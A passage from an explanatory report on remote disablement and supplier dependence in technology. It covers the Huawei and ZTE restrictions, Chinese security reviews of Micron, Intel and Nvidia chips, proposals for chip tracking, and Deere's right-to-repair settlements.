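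These accounts come from people defending a decision that damaged relations with China, and the government has not published the results of the exercise. The official announcement on 23 August 2018 did not rank the dangers. It excluded suppliers likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", without naming China or either company. Protectionism is an unlikely motive, though, because Australia had no large maker of mobile networks to protect. The Strategist's *Australia and the great Huawei debate* notes that Huawei could also keep selling other products there.

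*The campaign against Huawei*, an article in The Strategist that criticizes the ban, argues that American and Chinese spies could already collect most unencrypted Australian communications, so a backdoor in Huawei equipment would add little. If so, spying was a poor reason for the ban. The argument does not apply to sabotage, however, so it inadvertently strengthens the case that disruption mattered.

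### The main exclusions

| Buyer | Main restriction | Estimated cost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Excluded both companies from 5G in August 2018 | Up to $12 billion in lost output by 2035, in a study Huawei paid for | Still applies the 2018 test to suppliers |
| United States | Barred federal purchases in 2018, then paid small carriers to remove equipment | $4.98 billion for removal | Ban in force; Congress covered the funding gap in December 2024 |
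| Britain | Ended purchases of Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 | Up to £2 billion | Removal due by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | Agreed on partial removal with operators in July 2024 | No official total | Core deadline at the end of December 2026; next deadline in 2029 |
| European Union | Issued voluntary guidelines in January 2020 | Disputed | Binding law under negotiation |

The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), an Australian government agency, advises operators to check any 5G supplier, whatever its nationality, for exposure to foreign orders that conflict with Australian law.

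In the United States, the largest carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, but some small rural ones had bought its equipment because it was cheap. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them replace it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, then found that eligible costs came to $4.98 billion, so it could pay carriers only about 40 percent of those costs. Some carriers delayed the work or kept running equipment that the government considered dangerous. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than six years after the federal purchasing ban.

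Britain had more Huawei equipment to replace. On 28 January 2020 it barred the company from the network core and limited it to 35 percent of the edge. The cap left operators with a second supplier, but Gilding asked which parts of its network a country would be willing to put at greater risk. BT, the largest telecom company in Britain, expected to spend £500 million to comply.

In May 2020 the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, which would make them much harder to check. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. It expected this and the January restrictions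 together to delay 5G by two to three years.

Britain's decision is therefore weak evidence that fear of a Chinese kill switch had grown between January and July. The American sanctions had made dependence on Huawei's support a problem. Washington had also warned that using Huawei could limit intelligence sharing, and many Conservative MPs wanted a ban. The Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that American pressure contributed to the decision.

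Germany moved more slowly. Its agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica requires them to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They must also replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network by the end of 2029, but many Chinese radios can stay. This resembles the Norwegian and Lithuanian approach of keeping foreign equipment while limiting its maker's control. It gives less protection than disconnecting the equipment, because the radios may still need updates from Huawei. In November 2025 the German parliament gave the interior ministry broader powers to ban components.

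The EU's 5G toolbox guidelines recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers but left the decision to each country. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 members had restricted or excluded suppliers. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a law, also covering energy equipment, that would make removal compulsory. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), operators would have up to 36 months after the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' components from critical parts of mobile networks. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that the European Parliament had shortened this to two years, while Spain wanted up to four. Other governments have sought a more flexible deadline, and telecom executives opposed the plan, as Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned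 Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported.

In late November, the member states reportedly dropped a clause that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity threats. Politico revealed the change, and Kitson (2026) reported it in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. Governments feared Chinese trade retaliation. Without the clause, the EU could still exclude individual companies.

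Fear of retaliation makes governments' stated reasons harder to trust. Hartcher notes that Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore and Vietnam appeared to just choose other suppliers, which attracted less attention than Australia's ban. Sweden openly named Huawei and ZTE in October 2020, and the next year Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G order fell from about 11 percent to about 2 percent. Ericsson's chief executive had publicly criticised the Swedish ban. A protectionist motive is therefore less obvious than it seems, even though Ericsson is Huawei's main competitor and is based in Sweden.

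### Huawei's answers and its remaining customers

No government has publicly shown that Huawei equipment contains a kill switch or that Huawei has shut down a customer's network. Huawei told Reuters that it did not control its customers' networks, had never received a request to spy and would refuse one. Its critics point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The Chinese foreign ministry says they misread Chinese law. Even if Huawei intends to refuse, buyers cannot know whether it would be able to, so they cannot rely on its promise.

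In a submission to the Australian government, Huawei complained that it had never received formal notice of the bans or an explanation for them. It also pointed out that Ericsson and Nokia make some of their 5G equipment in China, and that Australian operators installed it without testing. That weakens the case for any ban based on where equipment is made. But the official who spoke to Hartcher considered control of the design more important, and by that standard Nokia equipment made in China is safer than Huawei's.

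RUSI's *Huawei, Not All the Way* argued that a complete ban in Britain would not solve the problem, because so many digital products contain Chinese parts. British inspectors also found faults in Huawei's code, and careless programming can let in attackers from any country. Bennett, a New Zealand technology journalist, suggests that depending on an increasingly hostile country would be a risk even if Huawei could neither spy nor shut anything down.

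Most countries did not impose an outright ban, and Huawei claims to operate in more than 170. Its customers include major operators in the Gulf, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Many of these countries have no serious security dispute with China and may worry as much about American surveillance as about Chinese surveillance. Some may have no affordable alternative.

### The effect on Huawei's sales

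Huawei remained the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, put its share of the global market at about 28 percent in 2019 and 30 percent in 2023. Those figures include Huawei's large sales in China, which obscure its losses abroad. Dell'Oro estimated its share outside China at about 18 percent in 2021, slightly behind Ericsson and Nokia.

The consultancy Strand Consult found that Chinese companies had supplied roughly half of Europe's 4G radio equipment but about 41 percent of its 5G equipment by 2022. In Germany, however, their share rose from 57 percent for 4G to 59 percent for 5G.

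Resistance to Huawei's equipment may have cost the company between $1.5 billion and about $5 billion in sales outside China in 2021, or 10 to 28 percent of what it would otherwise have sold there. This rough estimate assumes that the market outside China was worth $75 billion and that Huawei's share would have been between 20 and 25 percent without the restrictions, instead of 18. It includes sales lost because American sanctions made Huawei a less reliable supplier, so the effect of buyers' own fears was probably smaller.

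Judging by its accounts, Huawei seems to have been hurt more by losing suppliers than by losing customers. Its revenue from telecom operators fell by only about 5 percent between 2019 and 2021, to 282 billion yuan. Revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by almost half, to 243 billion yuan, after the sanctions cut off its supply of advanced chips. Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because of the chip shortage.

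The cost to operators is more uncertain. In 2019 the GSMA, a trade group for mobile operators, estimated that excluding Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of European 5G. Strand Consult, a frequent critic of Huawei, put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment in Europe at $3.5 billion. The GSMA included higher prices from reduced competition, while Strand left out equipment that operators would soon have replaced anyway. Strand's figure looks low beside the American programme, which needs almost $5 billion for small carriers alone. However, subsidised carriers have little reason to economise, and rural masts are expensive to reach.

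These costs help explain why some governments acted faster than others. Australia was choosing suppliers for a network that operators had barely begun to build, whereas German operators would have had to replace more than half of their 5G radios.

### How the United States stopped ZTE

The clearest case of a government disabling a telecom company is the US export ban on ZTE. In March 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. The US Department of Commerce also imposed a seven-year ban on American exports to the company, but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then falsely claimed to have disciplined employees involved in the violations, and on 15 April 2018 the department activated the ban.

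ZTE depended on Qualcomm for many of its phone chips, on Google for its version of Android and on other American companies for optical parts in its network equipment. American officials forbade other companies to supply ZTE, and that alone was enough to halt a company with about 75,000 employees. On 9 May, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased.

The ban also affected ZTE's customers. MTN, a South African company that runs mobile networks across Africa, began reviewing its contingency plans because it used ZTE equipment. The equipment kept working, but ZTE could no longer promise repairs or new parts. An operator that trusted both ZTE and the Chinese government, and had no dispute with the US government, could therefore still lose support because of a US decision.

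The US ban that disabled ZTE worked much like a lockout. In June 2018 the company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-selected compliance monitors for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had deposited the escrow money. The conditions were also political. President Trump had intervened in May, saying that too many Chinese jobs were at risk, and had linked the case to trade talks with China. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan that year.

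Huawei had more warning than ZTE and stockpiled chips before the strictest American rules took effect in September 2020. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

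## Chinese security reviews of foreign chips

China also depends on a rival's technology. Its companies train their best AI models largely on chips designed in the United States. Since 2023, its regulators have restricted some foreign chips on security grounds, much as Western governments restricted Huawei.

### How a cybersecurity review works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content, regulates data and runs the country's cybersecurity reviews. Under a 2017 law, operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and telecom networks, must apply for a review before they buy technology that might affect national security. If they use a product that has not passed, the government can fine them up to ten times the product's price. Since June 2020 the rules have also let government agencies start a review themselves, with the approval of a senior Communist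 Party commission.

An office within CAC handles each case and consults a dozen other agencies, including the commerce and state security ministries. The first stage normally takes 30 working days. If the agencies disagree, a further stage can add 90 working days or more.

Reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt infrastructure, and whether politics or trade disputes could interrupt its supply. The buyer must also get the supplier to promise that it won't illegally take control of the equipment, or cut off supplies or technical support without good reason. The rules therefore cover dependence on the supplier for support, as well as kill switches and backdoors. An American supplier might be unable to keep its promise if the US government banned its exports.

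CAC does not have to publish its evidence or reasoning, though it sometimes gives details. When it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022, after a cybersecurity review, it listed 16 violations.

### The ban on Micron

On 31 March 2023 CAC announced a review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Seven weeks later it said that Micron's products had relatively serious security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not describe the problems or name the affected products, so customers could not check the finding and Micron could not show that it had fixed anything.

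Memory chips are an unlikely place for a kill switch because a memory module has no network connection and only stores what the processor sends it. Micron's solid-state drives could more plausibly contain one, since they run their own firmware, which could destroy or withhold data. But CAC did not limit its ban to drives.

The timing of the Micron ban suggests retaliation. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and two months later it put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on its entity list. CAC announced the ban on 21 May 2023, the last day of a G7 summit at which leaders promised to reduce their dependence on China. Micron was also a convenient target because Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, sold similar chips. In the economic section's inequality, *d* was small, so Chinese buyers lost little by giving Micron up.

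Micron lost much more. In June 2023 it estimated that the ban put at risk about half of its sales to Chinese companies, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. The company continued to sell to Chinese makers of phones and cars, and still earned about 12 percent of its revenue in mainland China.

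### The call to review Intel

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group, called for a review of Intel. It complained about unreliable processors and frequent security flaws, and described Intel's Management Engine as a backdoor. The Management Engine is a small separate computer inside Intel's chipsets that can run while the main processor is off. On many business computers, the owner can enable it to let technicians restart or shut down the machine remotely, which makes it a remote disable feature.

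The association also pointed to a hidden setting that turns off most of the Management Engine. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found the setting in 2017 and linked it to an NSA programme for secure computers. The setting suggests that American officials saw the component as a risk to their own machines, but it does not show that they could use the component against anyone else's.

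CAC is not publicly known to have opened a formal review in the following year. Intel earned more than a quarter of its revenue in China, so the possibility of a review could have given Beijing leverage even without one.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on AI chip exports to China. It belongs to the company's Hopper generation but is much slower at many calculations than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. The Trump administration blocked its export in April 2025 and lifted the block in July.

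Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to stop the smuggling of more powerful chips. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Foster had already described a more drastic plan, in which chips would report their location and would not start without the proper export licence.

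CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the H20 became available again. It demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). CAC cited the lawmakers' proposals and said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips as mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia could have such technology without having put it in the H20. A summons is less formal than a review and need not end in a public decision.

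Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argued that a switch built into a chip would be "a gift to hackers" because anyone who gained control of it could use it. Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres, so the damage could spread widely. He compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He considered a phone's remote-wipe feature acceptable because it is optional and the user controls it.

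Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed for encrypted telephones and the US government announced in 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call. The chip sent a block of data that the police needed to recover the call's key, along with a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip verified. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt. Private buyers showed little interest in Clipper, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

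Clipper is fairly good evidence that buyers will refuse a product with government access when they can get a similar one without it, since free encryption software was already available. It is weaker evidence for Reber's warning about hackers, because Blaze's attack let users escape the government's access but did not let outsiders take it over. The sabotage of Juniper's firewalls would have been a better example of that danger. China's AI companies have a harder choice than telephone buyers did in 1993, because no Chinese chip fully matches Nvidia's best.

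Nvidia had a commercial reason to write the post, since it stood to lose sales if Congress required tracking features that customers disliked. CPO Magazine read the post as a message to American lawmakers at least as much as to China. The post gave buyers no way to verify the denial. However, a hidden switch in chips for China could, if someone found it, damage Nvidia's far larger business elsewhere, although Washington might still force the company to take that risk. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed data-centre chips for China brought in only $2.4 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

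### From the H20 to the H200

Despite the denial, Chinese officials discouraged the country's leading technology companies from using the H20 during the autumn of 2025, and in some cases banned it, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. The motive may have been partly political. The Financial Times had reported in August that Chinese leaders took offence when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

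In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, quickly asked about large orders. But a lawyer quoted in TV3's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai* said that Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H200 since January 2026.

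Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, while far more stayed in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The shortage drove up prices on the unofficial market, and by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason.

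### What could stop a data-centre GPU

AI data centres use graphics processing units (GPUs). When a modern Nvidia GPU starts up, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia could therefore use a signed update to limit the chip's speed or block certain kinds of work, much as Sony removed a function from the PlayStation 3.

The GPU also needs a driver, the program a server's operating system uses to send it work. Nvidia has used drivers and firmware to restrict a product before. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia announced the limit in advance, hoping to leave more cards for gamers, but then accidentally released a test driver that removed it.

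Some of Nvidia's data-centre software already checks for a licence. Companies need one for the software that divides a GPU among several virtual computers, and performance falls if the software cannot obtain it. An owner who uses the whole GPU directly does not need that licence. The firmware-based scheme described earlier would apply the check to the chip itself, which would halt when its licence ran out.

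Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and report what firmware it is running, using a secret key stored inside it. It does not disable the chip by itself, but a cloud service could refuse to send work or decryption keys to a chip that failed the check, which would make the chip useless for that service.

An H20 can run without an internet connection, using drivers installed from a file, so its owner could block remote commands by isolating its network. Isolation would not protect against a lock already in the firmware, as the Polish railway found with its trains. There is no public evidence of such a lock in the H20, but no public inspection has ruled one out.

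### The American bill

The Chip Security Act became less prescriptive as it moved through Congress. Critics feared that the 2025 version could lead to remote kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version does not require companies to include location tracking or a remote shut-off.

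The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, and periodic inspections would also count. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection.

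The strictest option, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains it, would have servers in known places ping a chip and time its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a ping, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer, unless someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it on a machine in Singapore.

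In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it.

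By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that both chambers still had to approve the final package. Even if the measure becomes law, it will only help officials find diverted chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the American lawmaker Foster plans to propose a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence to operate before it connected. CAC's claim about the H20 remains unproven, but Foster is openly proposing a remote disable feature for later chips.

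### The dispute over telemetry

Nvidia began developing location software while it was still opposing compulsory controls. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that customers could install themselves. The product, Fleet Intelligence, collects data about a chip's condition and performance and can help locate it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's server sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service. The program's source code is public, and it can read data but not change settings. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper chips such as the H20, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support its attestation checks.

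On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Three days later, senators publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what happens to companies that refuse.

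The change weakens Nvidia's promise of customer consent, though it does not contradict the company's denial of a kill switch. Reber had defended monitoring software on the grounds that customers used it with their knowledge and consent. A neocloud that must install the software to buy Nvidia's chips knows about it but has little practical choice.

Sharma imagined a chipmaker having to switch off the processors in an active defence system to comply with export controls. Fleet Intelligence is not known to include the controller this would require. Telemetry is a more immediate concern for anyone with smuggled chips. In October the security company Lava found 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses apparently in China, through monitoring pages their owners had left public. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that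 such addresses can be misleading and do not prove a breach of export controls.

### Why China restricted the chips

Fear of remote disablement, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining with Washington could each explain some of these decisions. They lead to different predictions.

| Motive | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of disablement | The strictest limits in sensitive systems, for all chips with similar controls | Micron's ban covered critical infrastructure | Micron's memory is an unlikely kill switch; some H200s entered China |
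| Support for domestic chips | Limits where Chinese chips are good enough, and pressure to buy them | Beijing wanted Chinese chips used to run models | Micron's South Korean competitors could also gain |
| Trade bargaining | Restrictions after American moves, and relief after concessions | Micron's ban followed American export controls | Beijing kept limiting the H200 after Washington allowed it |

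Of the possible motives, support for domestic chipmakers best fits Beijing's treatment of the H200. In July 2026 The Information reported that Beijing might allow companies fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training AI models, while asking them to prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips is largest in training. Officials had also considered making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Such a rule would guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers but do little to keep a kill switch out of Chinese data centres.

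Bargaining explains Beijing's action against Micron better than its refusal of the H200. If Beijing had restricted Nvidia's chips mainly to win access to better ones, it might have accepted the H200 when Trump offered it. But Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, which remained banned, so the refusal does not rule out bargaining.

Chinese buyers showed little fear that their chips would be remotely disabled. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card by October 2026, CNA reports. Even organisations linked to the Chinese military tried to obtain H200s through unofficial channels. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that in late 2025 a finance company owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to a firm that described a restricted Nvidia server in its loan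 documents. Smuggled chips would be the first target of any American kill switch, so their buyers either thought disablement unlikely or needed the computing power enough to risk it.

The Chinese government may reasonably judge the risk differently from a company. A company that loses its GPUs loses business, whereas the government has to consider losing much of the country's AI capacity at once, perhaps during a war over Taiwan. It can also fear dependence on US chips without believing they contain a kill switch. The US government stopped H20 sales for about three months in 2025 with an export rule alone. On 16 November 2026 it issued another rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably provide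 almost half of China's AI computing power. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

The wish to support Chinese chipmakers therefore comes partly from the fear of being cut off, so the two motives cannot be fully separated. Giving Chinese customers the keys that sign their chips' firmware would help test how much the fear of disablement matters, but Washington would be unlikely to allow it because American controls on the chips would become much harder to enforce.

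## Court cases and laws on software locks in farm equipment

American farmers have won some of the control over their machines that Nvidia's Chinese customers are unlikely to get. In 2026 Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere equipment, agreed to give its customers the software tools that clear faults, reset locks and register new parts. It had spent four years in court over those tools.

### Why a repaired tractor may not run

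A modern tractor has several small computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine and other systems. When a sensor detects a problem, a control unit stores a fault code and may cut the engine's power. Faults in the exhaust-cleaning system have the most drastic effects, because emissions rules have pushed manufacturers to make machines lose power in stages when owners ignore such faults. In the last stage, which farmers call limp mode, the tractor can do hardly any work.

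If an exhaust sensor fails during harvest, the farmer can install a new one, but the tractor may stay in limp mode until someone uses software to test the repair and reset the engine. A new control unit also needs programming for the particular tractor, which is a form of part pairing. The conditions for stopping the machine are already in its software, as they were in the Polish trains, so Deere does not have to send a command.

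The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law, says that Deere makes the only software capable of every electronic repair on its equipment, and that it had supplied the full version only to authorised dealers. Owners could buy a weaker tool called Customer Service Advisor. Deere replaced it with PRO Service in August 2025, according to Equipment World's *Deere to Settle “Right to Repair” Class Action Lawsuit for $99M*. The new tool lets owners program control units.

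PRO Service still lacked some functions a year later. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) gives Deere until 31 December 2026 to add several, including notices of known defects, more of the repair advice that Deere's technical centre sends to dealers, and the ability to diagnose and reprogram a machine without an internet connection. Some Deere machines have engines from another manufacturer, which the order does not publicly name. Owners of those machines cannot clear certain fault codes or reprogram the engine's computer until that manufacturer agrees.

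### The stolen harvesters of Melitopol

Some farm machines can also receive commands remotely. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. A local contact quoted in a CNN report republished by CTV News said the thieves could not even turn on the combine harvesters because of a remote lock.

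The evidence for this famous story is fairly thin. CNN relied on one unnamed person for its account of the locking, and *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) says only that the lock disabled some of the equipment. The German broadcaster DW partly supports the story, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish company whose machines were also stolen, mentioned a remote lock in comments on the dealer's Facebook posts. These reports do not establish whether the dealer or a manufacturer sent the command.

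Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) called the lock, with some irony, an ethical use of Deere's security system. The lock made the machines less valuable to the thieves, but it did not prevent the theft or bring the machines back. CNN's contact thought the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts, and said they seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock. Bypassing it may have been possible, since in August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated that he could take full control of a Deere touchscreen console if he had physical access to it.

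The writer Cory Doctorow drew a more worrying conclusion, that anyone able to stop the looters' harvesters could stop a farmer's too. The incident supports him for similarly equipped machines, but a tractor with no modem could not be stopped remotely. It is weaker evidence of what Deere would do to a customer, because the harvesters came from a dealer's premises, and locking them at the dealer's request would be much like locking a stolen phone for its owner. The American lawsuits against Deere were about repairs and did not depend on Deere ever having shut down a farmer's tractor remotely.

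### Copyright exemptions and a private agreement

Farmers first needed the legal right to bypass the software locks on their own tractors. American copyright law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2015 Deere opposed an exemption for vehicles, arguing that buyers received only an implied licence to use the software, and that changes to it could make machines unsafe or break emissions rules. The Librarian granted the exemption but delayed it for a year to give safety and environmental regulators time to respond.

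In 2018 the Librarian extended the exemption to mechanics working for the owner. The law still banned the sale of tools for breaking the locks, which seriously limited the exemption because few farmers could write their own software. DW reports that some American farmers used pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software instead.

In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm organisation in the United States. Deere promised owners and independent mechanics access to manuals and repair tools on fair terms. In return, the federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support right-to-repair laws that went further than the memorandum. Deere could withdraw if such a law passed. Similar agreements with other manufacturers soon covered most farm machinery sold in the country.

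Deere could break the promise it made in the memorandum with few consequences. According to 404 Media, farmers had little or no way to enforce the terms of such agreements, and the tools that Deere offered under them were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than the dealers' versions.

Colorado passed the first state law on repairing farm equipment in April 2023, three months after the memorandum. Since January 2024, the law has required manufacturers to provide owners and independent mechanics with the parts, software and manuals they need for repairs. It does not entitle owners or mechanics to disable safety systems, break emissions rules or increase an engine's power. Repair laws passed in New York in 2022 and Minnesota in 2023 covered many electronic products but left out farm equipment.

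### Two settlements with Deere

Farmers began suing Deere in January 2022, and a federal court in Illinois combined their cases. The farmers claimed that Deere had monopolised repairs by withholding its tools, which let dealers charge too much. In January 2025 the FTC and several states brought a similar case, adding that farmers had to wait longer for repairs. Deere called the FTC's case baseless, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. It also argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly. Its dealers are mostly independent businesses.

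No court decided who was right. Judge Iain Johnston, who is presiding over both cases, refused to end either early, but he was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. Deere settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing.

| | Farmers' class action | FTC and five states |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement filed | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Money | $99 million for farmers and legal costs | $1 million for the states' costs |
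| Access to repair tools | Ten years | Ten years, longer if Deere breaks the terms |
| Next step | Final hearing on 19 January 2027 | Remaining tools due by 31 December 2026 |

Both settlements let owners and independent mechanics license the tools on fair and reasonable terms. The FTC's order makes affordability part of what counts as fair and reasonable, so that Deere can't nominally comply while charging more than farmers can pay. Deere must also share any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that a tool in such wide use is no longer an experiment and is likely to affect competition.

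The FTC's order is a more credible commitment than the 2023 memorandum because Deere has to report regularly to regulators and a court can hold it in contempt for breaking the terms. The reports must include any complaints that dealers have retaliated against farmers who do their own repairs. The National Agricultural Law Center pointed out that the order still needed Johnston's signature when the parties filed it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

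Nathan Proctor of the consumer group US PIRG considered the FTC's settlement much better than the farmers' class settlement. The difference has since narrowed. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that Deere and the farmers' lawyers agreed to interpret both settlements' coverage of repair tools in the same way. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who had been a lead plaintiff, still objects that the class settlement pays farmers too little. Class members had until 4 December to object.

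The farmers' expert estimated the total overcharge at $190 million to $387.3 million (Neeley, 2026, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*). Spread over 200,000 farmers, that is $950 to about $1,940 each for repairs since January 2018, though the true average would be lower because the class is larger than that. The settlement recovers 26 to 53 percent of the estimated overcharge before legal fees. Repair access may be worth more to farmers than the cash. News From The States cites an estimate of $293.9 million to $648 million from the settlement's website, though the lawyers seeking approval have an interest in a high figure.

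### Emissions, safety and theft

Deere's worry about emissions has some basis, since some owners of diesel vehicles pay mechanics to remove the exhaust-cleaning equipment. But a farmer who has replaced a faulty sensor wants to restart a tractor that meets the rules. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said the Clean Air Act allows temporary overrides of emissions controls for repairs. The FTC's order requires Deere to let owners restart an engine after an emissions shutdown, but only in connection with a repair.

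A badly programmed control unit could also make a heavy machine dangerous. That is a reason to check the software and the repair, but it does not explain why only an authorised dealer should be allowed to do the checking. Deere decided to let PRO Service users program control units, which suggests that it thought the risk was manageable. Its statement welcoming the FTC settlement still mentioned equipment safety (Power Progress, *Deere, FTC settle farmer’s right to repair dispute*, 2026).

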